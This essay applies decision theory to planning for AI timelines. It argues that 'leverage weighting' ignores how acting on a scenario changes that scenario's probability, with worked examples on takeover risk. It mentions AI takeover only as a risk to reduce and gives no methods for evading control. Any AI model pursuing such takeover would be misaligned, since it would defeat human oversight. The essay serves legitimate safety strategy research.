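# When acting on an AI scenario changes how likely it is

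## What is leverage weighting, and what does it take for granted?

Leverage weighting is a way of deciding which possible futures to plan for. It is common among people who work on the safety and governance of advanced AI. They have to choose projects now without knowing when AI able to transform the world will arrive, which company or country will build it, or how much warning anyone will get. The planner describes several possible futures, estimates how likely each is and how much good their own work would do in it, and favours those where the product of the two estimates is large. So a researcher can think that transformative AI is probably fifteen years off and still spend most of the year on work that would only be useful if it were two years off.

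People who fund, publish, lobby or start companies because of an AI scenario also help determine how AI develops, so their work can make that scenario more or less likely. Planners usually ignore this effect and treat a forecast's likelihoods as fixed. The effect is often far too small to matter, but when it isn't, a plan that would help in every scenario they considered can still do harm by making a bad one more likely.

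### The calculation

A scenario here means a description of how AI development might go that is specific enough to plan for. "AI systems do all AI research, without human help, by the end of 2027" is a scenario; "AI goes badly" is not. Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if that scenario were the actual one. The rule is then

weight of a scenario = its probability × the planner's leverage in it

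and the planner gives each scenario attention in proportion to its weight.

Suppose a small research team has one year of work to assign. It groups possible futures by when AI research becomes fully automated. It measures leverage by how much the year's work would reduce the risk of AI takeover (AI systems gaining control of the future against human wishes), in hundredths of a percentage point. The figures in this example are invented.

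| Full automation of AI research | Probability | Leverage | Product | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 2028 to 2035 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 40% |
| After 2035 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 12% |

The 2027 scenario is the least likely of the three and gets nearly half the attention, because a year's work does three times as much good there as in the middle one. (Splitting the year in proportion is a rule of thumb. If leverage stayed the same however much work the team piled in, the best plan would be to put everything on 2027. Some spreading makes sense because the tenth person on a problem usually adds less than the first.)

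Trevor Levin did a version of this calculation for a career decision in *Timelines to what?*, a post in Multiplier, the newsletter of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Instead of the probabilities in the table above, he used "decision importance", which is how much of the decision-making that matters most for AI's effect on the world falls in each period. He took his figures from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt: 15% before 2029, 25% for 2029–2032, 20% for 2033–2036 and 40% later. He then gave work before 2029 three times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, and work after 2036 a third. The resulting weights were about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, so the last period went from the largest share to the smallest.

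The decision was whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make a person 40% more effective in each later year up to 2036. Without leverage weighting, the degree comes out ahead, with a simple count giving 63 points with it and 60 without. With leverage weighting, it comes out behind, at roughly 61 with it and 87 without, because the student misses the years that now count most. Levin warns that his multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", since he adapted them from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. But the result would hold even if they were off by a fair amount, because on the same simple count the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the eight years after it.

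### Arguments for short and for long timelines

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to transform the world will arrive within a few years. The usual reason for giving this view extra weight in planning is neglectedness. If such AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each of them counts for more. If it takes fifteen years, governments and large institutions will probably turn to the problem, and one more researcher will add little. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that planners know roughly which companies, techniques and governments would matter in 2027 but can only guess for 2040. He also points out that someone who wrongly expects an early date has time to change plans, unlike someone who wrongly expects a late one.

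Another reason is that a hurried arrival may be more dangerous, which would leave more risk to remove. But higher risk doesn't always mean more leverage. Suppose a piece of work multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 1.1. If the chance of a good outcome starts at 50%, the work adds about 2.4 percentage points. It adds about 0.8 points if the chance starts at 90%, 0.9 at 10%, and 0.1 at 1%. On this model, called the logistic success curve, leverage is greatest when the chance of a good outcome is near 50%, and it falls off on both sides. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at 30% on short timelines and 5% on long ones should therefore lean towards working on short timelines, while someone who puts it at 95% and 60% should lean towards long ones.

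The second person is "playing to their outs". In card games, an out is a card that would still win a losing hand, and a player who is behind plays as if it were coming. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommended this attitude to people who think humanity is very likely doomed. In Delaney's version, these people should notice that humanity survives mostly in futures where AI took a long time to develop, and invest in those futures.

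Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor make a fuller case against favouring short timelines in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy conditional on a timeline, set aside how likely each timeline is, and compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They accept the points about neglectedness and risk, but argue that extra years let money, staff and knowledge compound and give everyone longer to work out what to do. By their figures, the effective altruism movement, from which much of this field grew, has expanded by 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six.

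For reducing the risk of takeover, they think leverage is probably highest if AI is two to ten years away. The best timelines are nearer two years for researchers and policy staff who can start today, and nearer ten for donors, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. For improving the future if no takeover happens, such as by preventing a coup by people who control AI, they favour timelines of ten years or more. These views rest partly on their tentative estimates of how good a future without a takeover would be on each timeline.

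So how much leverage short timelines have depends on who is planning. Delaney thinks that staff at the leading AI developers should plan for very early dates and high-school students for later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. He guesses that the field overall should aim at about the 30th percentile, the date by which the planner thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived.

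Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, starts from the forecast instead. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100, and he thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly that shape. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early, gives 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Someone who acted as if the most likely of these were certain would be unprotected if AI came earlier and would miss the opportunities available if it came later.

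Ord recommends hedging, by which he means leaning somewhat further towards short timelines than the raw probabilities justify. He suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on short timelines. He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to go from plan to influence. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He acknowledges that neglectedness is a further multiplier in favour of direct work now, and that it sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

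A commenter on the essay accepted the wide distribution but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. One reason was again leverage, since short timelines are more neglected, easier to target and riskier. The other was the claim that work aimed at an early date carries over fairly well if AI comes late, and better than work aimed at a late date does if AI comes early. The commenter's dates differ somewhat from the essay's, but most of the disagreement is about the second factor in the formula.

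### Probabilities that the planner can move

Leverage weighting takes the first factor, the likelihood of each scenario, as given. Delaney poses his question "for a given (broad) timelines distribution", and MacAskill and Taylor leave the likelihoods for their readers to fill in. Ord compares a minister who ignores early dates to a mayor who hears that there is a 20% chance of the nearby volcano erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. His point is that uncertainty doesn't entitle anyone to pick the convenient outcome, but his example also has a fixed likelihood, since the chance of an eruption stays at 20% whether or not the mayor evacuates the town. The chance of advanced AI arriving in 2027 depends on what people do, because people have to build it, pay for it and permit it, and some of them read forecasts that could affect their decisions.

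These writers probably wouldn't deny this. Ord notes that US export controls on chips, which the White House drafted with shorter timelines in mind, may by 2035 have pushed China into building its own chip industry and helped it get ahead. The formula can't account for such effects because it uses one fixed probability per scenario, whatever the planner does. Playing to one's outs also leaves them out. If the futures in which humanity survives are mostly slow ones, that may be because somebody slowed AI down. In that case, the job is to bring the slow scenario about, which takes different work from preparing for it.

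*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gave sociologists a name for beliefs that act on their own subject. In its invented example, the Last National Bank is solvent in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it isn't. Enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money to ruin the bank. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defines it, "a false definition of the situation" leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true". By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet cannot alter its orbit. In a footnote, Merton calls a prediction that fails because it changes what people do a "suicidal prophecy".

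In Merton's strict case, the belief is false at the start and true at the end. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, loosened "false" to "false or arbitrary", because it is often hard to say what the true state of things was before anybody acted. For example, when police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was violent to begin with. Biggs therefore uses a counterfactual, asking whether the crowd would have gone home quietly if the police had held back. If so, a different belief would have made a different reality. He also kept a condition he finds implicit in Merton, that at least some of the participants must misread what happened and think that their belief merely followed the facts.

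For AI scenarios, a weaker effect than the one Merton defined is enough to cause problems. In this weaker sense, a belief or forecast is self-fulfilling if it causes behaviour that makes it more likely to come true, and self-defeating if it causes behaviour that makes it less likely. Suppose a planner gives full automation by 2027 a probability of 20%, and acting on that estimate raises the probability to 22%. This doesn't meet Merton's definition, because the planner need not hold any false belief, the scenario will still most likely not happen, and the planner may have foreseen the effect. But the plan has changed the same probability that the planner used to justify it.

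The same forecast can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, depending on how people act on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *What if the timelines are correct?* (March 2025) that powerful AI might arrive towards the end of 2026 or in 2027, and discussed policies that a government might adopt. He had been advocating investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation. If a government makes those investments because it expects AI soon, it adds to the supply of two things that AI developers badly need, and to that extent the forecast is self-fulfilling. The effect is probably weaker for 2027 than for the early 2030s, since chip plants and power stations take years to build. If the government instead requires outside testing of every new model before release, it puts what Clark calls "friction into the AI development process", and the forecast becomes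 somewhat self-defeating. Clark also recommends closer monitoring of how AI is changing the economy, which would be useful but roughly neutral, since it probably wouldn't change when powerful AI arrives.

Clark instead sorted these policies by whether they would still be useful if a forecast was wrong. He called investment in chips and power, and monitoring of the economy, "no regret" actions because they are useful whether powerful AI comes in 2030, 2035 or 2040, whereas a government might regret compulsory testing if AI turned out to be further off. This test is sensible, but a chip plant and a statistics office both pass it, even though only the chip plant is likely to make powerful AI arrive sooner.

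## What does leverage weighting leave out of the sum?

A planner who backs the chip plant changes how likely early AI is, and leverage weights don't account for that change. Writing out the full expected value shows where it enters the sum.

Let a be the amount of some activity, such as researcher-years on a project or dollars of lobbying. Let p_s(a) be the probability of scenario s if the planner does that amount, and let v_s(a) be how good the outcome would be, on average, if s were the actual scenario. The scenarios have to cover every possibility without overlapping, so their probabilities add up to one. The expected value is

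V(a) = Σ p_s(a) · v_s(a)

where Σ means "add up over all the scenarios".

### The two effects of an action

Suppose the planner does slightly more. A weighted average can move because the things in it change or because the weights do, and the product rule of calculus gives the total:

V′(a) = Σ p_s · v_s′ + Σ p_s′ · v_s

A prime marks the rate at which something changes as a rises. The sum containing v_s′ is the in-scenario effect: the action makes things go better or worse within each scenario, and each change counts in proportion to the scenario's probability. The sum containing p_s′ is the scenario-shift effect: the action makes some scenarios more likely and others less, and each change counts in proportion to how good the scenario is. (A large action also has a cross effect, equal to the change in probability times the change in value, but it is negligible when both changes are small.)

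Leverage is v_s′, so the product of probability and leverage in the research team's table is p_s · v_s′. Leverage weighting includes only this in-scenario effect. Delaney describes the same effect in words, writing that planners should in theory weigh their impact across all timelines by how likely each one is.

Probabilities always add up to one, so when one scenario becomes more likely, others become less likely, and the p_s′ add up to zero. If every future became better by the same amount, the extra value would therefore cancel out and the scenario-shift effect would not change. A planner needs to know only how much better the future would be in one scenario than in another, not how good it will be in absolute terms. If an action makes AI by 2027 less likely, the planner also has to say which scenario becomes more likely instead, because the value of the shift depends on both.

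Anyone who leaves out the scenario-shift effect assumes either that the action doesn't change how likely each scenario is, or that the scenarios it shifts probability between are equally good. People who give 2027 extra weight partly because a hurried arrival is more dangerous can't make the second assumption, since that danger is also a reason to care about making 2027 less likely.

MacAskill and Taylor's note for Forethought nearly includes the missing effect. They assign zero value to a future in which AI takes over, so the value of a timeline is the chance of avoiding takeover multiplied by the value of the future without takeover. They then separate "takeover impact", which changes the chance, from "trajectory impact", which changes the value. This is the product rule again, but they apply it only after fixing the date, so they hold the probability of the timeline itself constant.

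### Updating the forecast is not enough

Keeping the forecast up to date does not solve the problem, because a planner can do so without comparing how different plans would affect the probabilities. Suppose the research team finds that its own work and that of many others has raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2027 from 20% to 22%, and that the chances of the other two scenarios have shrunk in proportion. The team redoes its table, and 2027's share of attention rises from 48% to 51%. If the extra attention raises the probability again, the team revises again. The figures may eventually settle, with an accurate forecast and weights that match it, without the team ever asking whether a different use of the year would have kept the probability at 18%, and whether that would have been better.

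Machine learning researchers call a choice that has settled in this way "performatively stable". They use the term for models whose predictions change what they predict. A bank, for example, trains a model on old loans to predict who will default. Customers then change their payment habits to get a better score, so they no longer behave like the customers in the training data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) defines a performatively stable model as the best one for the data that its own use produces. A "performatively optimal" model does best once customers have reacted to it, and it need not be the stable one.

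Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give an example small enough to do by hand. The modeller chooses a number θ between −1 and 1 and suffers a loss of θ times z, where z is a data point whose average depends on θ. Let that average be 2θ + 1 (the original has letters in place of the 2 and the 1). The expected loss is then θ(2θ + 1), and its derivative is

(2θ + 1) + 2θ

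A modeller who treats the data as fixed gets only the part in brackets. The other 2θ comes from the data's reaction. With both parts included, the lowest loss is −0.125, at θ = −0.25. A modeller who ignores the reaction and keeps taking small steps to reduce the loss on the current data ends up where 2θ + 1 = 0, at θ = −0.5. That is twice the optimal value, and the loss there is zero, the same as at θ = 0. A modeller who instead jumps each time to the best choice for the current data keeps swinging between −1 and 1.

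This also applies outside prediction. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that a gradient estimate "has two terms" when the same parameter appears both in a probability distribution and in the quantity averaged over it. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) uses the chain rule to derive a similar pair of terms, one for the function and one for the distribution.

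How far the stable choice can be from the optimal one depends on how strongly the data react. In their survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give this limit:

distance between the two choices ≤ 2Lε / γ

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If the data don't react at all, ε is zero and the two choices are the same, as *Performative Prediction* points out. Comets and volcanoes don't react, so a planner loses nothing by treating their probabilities as fixed.

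The limit holds only under strong assumptions about the shape of the loss. It doesn't apply even to the θ example, because the loss there is a straight line on any fixed data, which makes γ zero. Nobody has shown that AI strategy meets these assumptions, so planners can use the general lesson that the error depends on how strongly the world reacts, but they can't rely on the guarantee. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that real-world experiments are rare in this field partly because an organisation, such as the bank, sees only the reaction to the model it used. Planners likewise can't observe how likely early AI would have been under the plan they rejected.

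### Why prevention scores zero

Some actions do good only by making a bad scenario less likely. Suppose two governments sign an agreement that makes a hurried race less probable but wouldn't help if the race happened anyway. Every v_s′ is zero, so leverage weighting assigns the agreement no value, however bad the race would be.

The value of shifting probability from one scenario to another is the amount of probability moved times the difference in their chances of a good outcome. Moving one percentage point from a race with a 60% chance of a good outcome to a slower scenario with an 80% chance adds 0.2 percentage points to the overall chance of a good outcome. If the race has only a 10% chance, the same shift adds 0.7 points. Leverage weighting counts the shift as zero in both cases, so the error grows as the race gets worse.

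The logistic success curve adds to the problem because leverage is almost zero when a good outcome is very unlikely. A planner who follows the weights will therefore tend to neglect nearly hopeless scenarios, even though those are the most valuable to avoid.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) argues that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it first appears, because a world that needed saving was probably a badly run one. The essay treats the value of the future as the product of two factors: the chance of getting through this century without a catastrophe that destroys nearly all of that value, and how well things go after that, which it calls flourishing. In an invented example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19%, while the badly run world has a 38% risk and flourishing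 of 1%.

On the same figures, the well-run world is worth 0.98 × 0.19, or about 0.186, and the badly run one is worth 0.62 × 0.01, or about 0.006. Moving one percentage point of probability from the badly run world to the well-run one therefore adds 0.0018, almost as much as the 0.0019 added by removing the entire 38% risk of catastrophe from the badly run world.

Real estimates also differ widely between scenarios. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes a series of situations in which less and less effort goes into addressing the danger that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. His estimates of takeover risk rise from 7% in the situation with the most effort to 75% in the one with the least. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst situation to the best would cut the overall risk by 0.68 percentage points, though a shift across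 the whole range is hard to imagine. In the worst situation, hardly anyone is working on the problem, and the plan is to focus on increasing political will, which would move the world out of that situation if it succeeded.

A defender of leverage weighting could reply that this work does have leverage if the planner defines the scenarios properly. If a scenario describes only where the world starts, then escaping that starting point counts as an improvement within the scenario. Or the planner could sort futures by how hard AI research actually is to automate. No plan changes that difficulty, so every p_s′ would be zero, and the effect of moving the date earlier or later would show up in v_s′.

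This reply is correct, and leverage weighting leaves nothing out if planners can't affect which scenario happens. But most scenarios in common use describe when AI arrives, whether there is a race or who wins, and these depend partly on what planners do. A planner who assumes that full automation comes by the end of 2027 can't give any work credit for delaying it to 2030.

### The break-even point

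Plenty of work has both effects. A safety team that prepares for AI by 2027 may improve the outcome in that scenario and also, by publishing useful methods or adding to the sense of urgency, make the scenario slightly more likely. With just two scenarios, one hard and one easier, the good and the harm cancel when

δ(v_E − v_H) = p_H · g

The symbols are:

- p_H, the probability of the hard scenario before the work;
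- v_H and v_E, the values of the hard and the easier scenario;
- g, how much the work improves the value of the hard scenario;
- δ, how much probability the work moves from the easier scenario to the hard one.

If δ is larger than this, the work does net harm, even though it helps in the hard scenario and does no damage in the easier one. (The exact version subtracts g from the difference in brackets, because the hard scenario has improved by the time the extra probability arrives. For small g this hardly matters.)

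Dividing both sides by p_H and by the difference in value gives δ/p_H = g/(v_E − v_H). Work that closes 1% of the gap in value between the two scenarios breaks even when it makes the hard one 1% more likely, for instance by raising its probability from 20% to 20.2%.

Suppose the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if full automation comes by the end of 2027 and 80% if it comes later. The research team's year of work raises the 60% to 60.03%, which closes 0.15% of the 20-point gap. This benefit disappears if the work also raises the probability of the 2027 scenario from 20% to 20.03%.

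Few small teams could move the arrival of advanced AI by even that much. But the good the team does is also very small, so the team can't judge by the size of δ alone and has to compare it with g.

### What Forethought's estimates imply

In an appendix to their Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor each estimate how good the future would be on their three timelines if AI doesn't take over. The scale runs from 0, the value of a future after takeover, to 1, the value of the best achievable future. These estimates make a fuller calculation possible.

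Each value is the product of four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war, ruins the outcome, that enough people with good enough values have influence, and that those people then reason and bargain their way to a good result. Taylor's figures for 2027, for example, are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21.

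| Full automation by the end of | Taylor's value | MacAskill's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's numbers are much lower mainly because he thinks few starting points lead to a near-best future. He puts the probability of good enough values at 16% for 2027, compared with Taylor's 57%.

Taylor and MacAskill use the table to compare work aimed at different dates. On Taylor's figures, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 times as much on the 2035 timeline as on the 2027 one, so someone should aim at 2027 only if they can cut takeover risk by at least 29% more there. On MacAskill's figures, the margin is 54%. Both comparisons measure leverage and leave out the value of making one date more likely than another.

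Pricing such a move takes two more assumptions, which are not theirs. Assume that the 2027 scenario has a probability of 20%, and that the chance of avoiding takeover is 60% in that scenario and 80% in the later ones. One percentage point less takeover risk in 2027 is then worth, on Taylor's figures,

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.00042

and moving one percentage point of probability from 2027 to 2035 is worth

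0.01 × (0.80 × 0.27 − 0.60 × 0.21) = 0.00090

The table gives the same calculation for both of them, and for a move to 2045.

| Change | On Taylor's values | On MacAskill's values |
|---|---|---|
| One point less takeover risk in the 2027 scenario | 0.00042 | 0.000088 |
| One point of probability from 2027 to 2035 | 0.00090 | 0.00028 |
| One point of probability from 2027 to 2045 | −0.00014 | 0.00008 |

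By Taylor's estimates, moving one percentage point of probability from 2027 to 2035 is worth about twice as much as cutting takeover risk in the 2027 scenario by one point. By MacAskill's, it is worth about three times as much. A project that cuts that risk by one point therefore does net harm if it also moves more than about 0.5 points of probability from 2035 to 2027 (Taylor) or 0.3 points (MacAskill). These ratios compare the value of each point, but a comparison of whole projects also depends on which kind of point is easier to get. The estimates also come from guesses about worlds in which AI happened to arrive late, and may not apply to a world where somebody slowed it down.

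The assumed 20% affects only the value of the risk reduction, which is proportional to it. Reducing risk in the 2027 scenario by one percentage point would be worth more than moving one percentage point of probability to 2035 only if the 2027 scenario had a probability above 43% on Taylor's values, or 64% on MacAskill's. In Multiplier, Levin used Greenblatt's estimate of about a 25% chance of full automation by September 2028, so 20% by the end of 2027 is probably generous.

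The assumption that takeover is more likely in 2027 matters more for Taylor's result. If the chance of avoiding it were 80% on every timeline, moving a point to 2035 would be worth 0.00048 on her values, only slightly more than the 0.00042. On his values, it would be worth 0.00019.

Moving to 2045 loses value on Taylor's values and gains it on MacAskill's. The scenario-shift effect can therefore be positive or negative, so a planner can't account for it just by adding a bonus to anything that delays AI.

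The low values for 2045 come mostly from the two researchers' views about China. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) at 10% on the 2027 timeline, 30% on the 2035 one and 50% on the 2045 one. If it does, she thinks there is about a 50% chance that a handful of people end up in control. MacAskill puts the chance that the US wins the race at 95%, 80% and 50% on the same timelines. But Taylor thinks a coup in a dominant US is less likely on longer timelines, with a 22% chance for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045. Someone who doubts that China will draw level, or that this would be so much worse, should put a higher value on 2045.

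Taylor's loss also depends on a discrepancy in her figures. Her four probabilities for 2045 (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to about 0.157, but her total is given as 0.14. With 0.157, the loss from moving a point to 2045 almost disappears.

The sign can also depend on whose interests count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a "person-affecting" stance, judging the timing of AI by what it does for people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since those people will die of something else if they wait too long. Its models suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Planners who accept this view would often count a shift towards later dates as a loss, while someone thinking mainly of future generations might count it as a gain.

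MacAskill and Taylor warn readers not to rely on their numbers. They say the calculation makes simplifying assumptions "that we think are too strong". Taylor calls her figures for three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels "particularly un-confident" about one of his. They had expected longer timelines to come out best and were surprised by how much China mattered. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have led them to rate the future highest on the 2027 timeline. They think the important point is conceptual, that the value of a future without takeover belongs in the calculation.

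Such a change would matter a great deal here. If Taylor's values for 2027 and 2035 were swapped, moving a point of probability from 2027 to 2035 would be worth only 0.00006, and a point less takeover risk in 2027 would be worth 0.00054. The gap between the two scenarios would then be so small that only the exact version of the break-even rule works. Under that version, the project that cuts takeover risk by a full point could make AI by 2027 about 16 percentage points more likely before it did any net harm, compared with about half a point on her published figures.

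## When may a scenario be treated as fixed?

The difficulty of automating AI research is safe to use as a scenario because no plan changes it. Decision theorists have asked for such scenarios since the 1950s, and their reasons explain what goes wrong when a plan can change the scenario.

### States that depend on acts

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician L. J. Savage described a decision as a choice between acts by someone who doesn't know which of several states the world is in. To score an act, the person multiplies the value of its outcome in each state by that state's probability and adds the results. Each state has the same probability whichever act the person chooses, and leverage weighting treats scenarios the same way.

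*The Sure Thing Principle*, by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, quotes Savage's example of a businessman thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. That is sensible, because his purchase won't affect the election. The blog post *Marlboro Man* recounts an example from Jeffrey's last book, in which a smoker reasons the same way. He will be glad to have smoked whether his life is long or short, so he smokes. His mistake is to forget that smoking affects how long he will live. According to Jeffrey, Savage meant the sure-thing principle to apply only when the act doesn't change the probability of the state of the world.

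Jeffrey had already analysed this mistake in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". His example is an argument for nuclear disarmament, though people use the same form of argument to conclude that a country is better off armed whatever happens. If war comes, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons. If peace lasts, it will be safer without them, since there can be no nuclear accidents. So the country should disarm. Michael Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* gives the outcomes these values, on the assumption that a rival country will copy the choice:

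| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming "dominates" arming, meaning it is better in every state. But for someone who believes in deterrence, it doesn't follow that they should disarm, because they think disarming makes war more likely. The blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) quotes the premise that Jeffrey found missing: "the probabilities of the conditions are the same, no matter which act is performed."

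In Titelbaum's version, someone who believes in deterrence puts the chance of war at 10% if the country arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30, so arming is the better choice, even though disarming is better by 50 whether there is war or peace. That gain of 50 is disarming's in-scenario effect. Disarming also raises the chance of war by 70 percentage points, and war is worse than peace by 100, so its scenario-shift effect is −70.

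With these values, disarming would still be right unless it raised the chance of war by more than 50 percentage points. The objection that the act affects the state therefore succeeds only if the effect is large enough to outweigh the advantage of disarming within each state. A supporter of disarmament could also accept that weapons deter deliberate attacks but claim that they make accidental war more likely by the same amount. The total chance of war would then be the same with or without disarmament, and the original argument would work.

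Charlow (2022), in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, calls arguments like this one "spurious": if there is war we should disarm, if there is peace we should disarm, and there will be one or the other, so we should disarm. Such arguments are tempting because they look like ordinary logic, but Charlow proposes that accepting their premises doesn't commit anyone to the conclusion. The claim that "whether or not there is a race, we are better off having prepared for one" has the same problem if the preparations make a race more likely.

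Jeffrey's solution was to replace the probability of each state in the formula, P(S), with its probability given the act, P(S | A), as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains. When the act gives the person no evidence about the state, the two probabilities are equal and the two formulas agree.

### Self-insurance and self-protection

Economists who study risk make a similar distinction. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker called spending that makes a loss smaller "self-insurance" and spending that makes it less likely "self-protection". A sprinkler system is self-insurance against fire, while safer wiring is self-protection.

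If the planner counts the arrival of a hard scenario as the loss, self-insurance works through the in-scenario effect and self-protection works through the scenario-shift effect. Whether an action is self-insurance or self-protection depends on which event the planner counts as the loss. For example, research that would cut takeover risk if AI arrived in 2027 is self-insurance against early arrival but self-protection against takeover.

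Ehrlich and Becker also showed that insurance can lead people to spend more on self-protection if the insurer charges less to customers who make a fire less likely. No insurer charges AI planners more when their work makes a race more likely, so they have to account for that added risk themselves.

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that the more someone fears a disaster, the more they should spend on self-insurance, which reduces the damage, but not always on self-protection, which makes the disaster less likely. Suppose an owner has $100,000 and faces a 50% chance of a flood that would destroy $80,000 of it. For $10,000, the owner can either limit the damage to $56,000 or build a wall that cuts the chance of a flood to 35%. Either measure reduces the average loss by $12,000. The last column of the table gives the certain sum that a cautious owner would consider just as good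 as the gamble, if each doubling of wealth matters equally to them. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

| | Left if no flood | Left after a flood | Chance of flood | Average | Worth to a cautious owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 20 | 50% | 60 | 44.7 |
| Limit the damage | 90 | 34 | 50% | 62 | 55.3 |
| Build the wall | 90 | 10 | 35% | 62 | 41.7 |

An owner who cares only about the average outcome would pay for either measure. The cautious owner would pay to limit the damage but would rather do nothing than build the wall, because the wall leaves only $10,000 if the flood comes anyway.

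Money spent trying to prevent a race can't be spent on safety work if the race happens. Extreme worry about a race is therefore not in itself a reason to favour prevention over preparation. A planner who wants only to maximise the chance of avoiding takeover doesn't have this difficulty and can compare averages, but still has to estimate both effects.

### Choosing scenarios that nobody can change

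Savage's formula gives the right answer for disarmament if the states describe how events would respond to each choice. The deterrence believer's probabilities fit three such states:

| State | Probability | Arm | Disarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| War comes either way | 10% | −100 | −50 |
| War comes only if the country disarms | 70% | 0 | −50 |
| Peace lasts either way | 20% | 0 | 50 |

The country's choice doesn't change any of these probabilities. Arming still scores −10 and disarming −30, but disarming no longer dominates, because it is worse in the middle row.

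The same fix works for AI. The planner defines scenarios by a fact such as how much computing power and research it would take to automate AI research, starting from today's knowledge. A breakthrough next year would complete some of that work but wouldn't change how much was left as of today. The date when AI research is automated depends on both this fact and what people do, so the planner treats that date as an outcome.

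The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes, preparing for AI to arrive by the end of 2027 or pressing for delay. It thinks there is a 25% chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is easy and the government does neither, AI has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The chance of avoiding takeover is 60% if AI arrives by then and 70% if it arrives later. Preparing raises the chance of avoiding takeover after an early arrival from 60% to 62%, while pressing for delay cuts the chance of an early arrival from 80% to 40%. If AI research is hard to automate, AI arrives after 2027 anyway, and the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% under both programmes.

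| Technical fact | Probability | Prepare for 2027 | Press for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to automate | 25% | AI by end of 2027: 80%; takeover avoided: 63.6% | AI by end of 2027: 40%; takeover avoided: 66% |
| Difficult to automate | 75% | AI by end of 2027: 0%; takeover avoided: 80% | AI by end of 2027: 0%; takeover avoided: 80% |
| Overall | | AI by end of 2027: 20%; takeover avoided: 75.9% | AI by end of 2027: 10%; takeover avoided: 76.5% |

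With neither programme, the chance of avoiding takeover in the easy case would be 62%. Preparing therefore has a leverage of 1.6 points in that case, and pressing for delay has a leverage of 4 points. Multiplying by the 25% probability gives 0.4 points for preparing and 1.0 for delay, so leverage weighting correctly favours delay. If the government had used arrival dates as its scenarios, preparing would still have scored 0.4 (20% times 2 points), but delay would have scored zero.

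To make this repair, a planner has to separate beliefs about how difficult AI is from beliefs about how much companies will spend and what governments will allow, because forecasters usually publish dates that combine them. The planner also needs scenarios for how other developers would respond to each plan. According to Titelbaum, Jeffrey changed the formula partly because he worried that people sometimes can't find states that are independent of their acts. A planner who can't find such states has to estimate the scenario-shift effect directly.

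### Finding that AI is late and making it late

To work out what delaying AI would achieve, a planner should ask how well things would go if we took the world as it is and changed the arrival date. This is called "intervening". It differs from "conditioning" on late arrival, which means keeping only the futures in which AI arrives late, whatever the reason.

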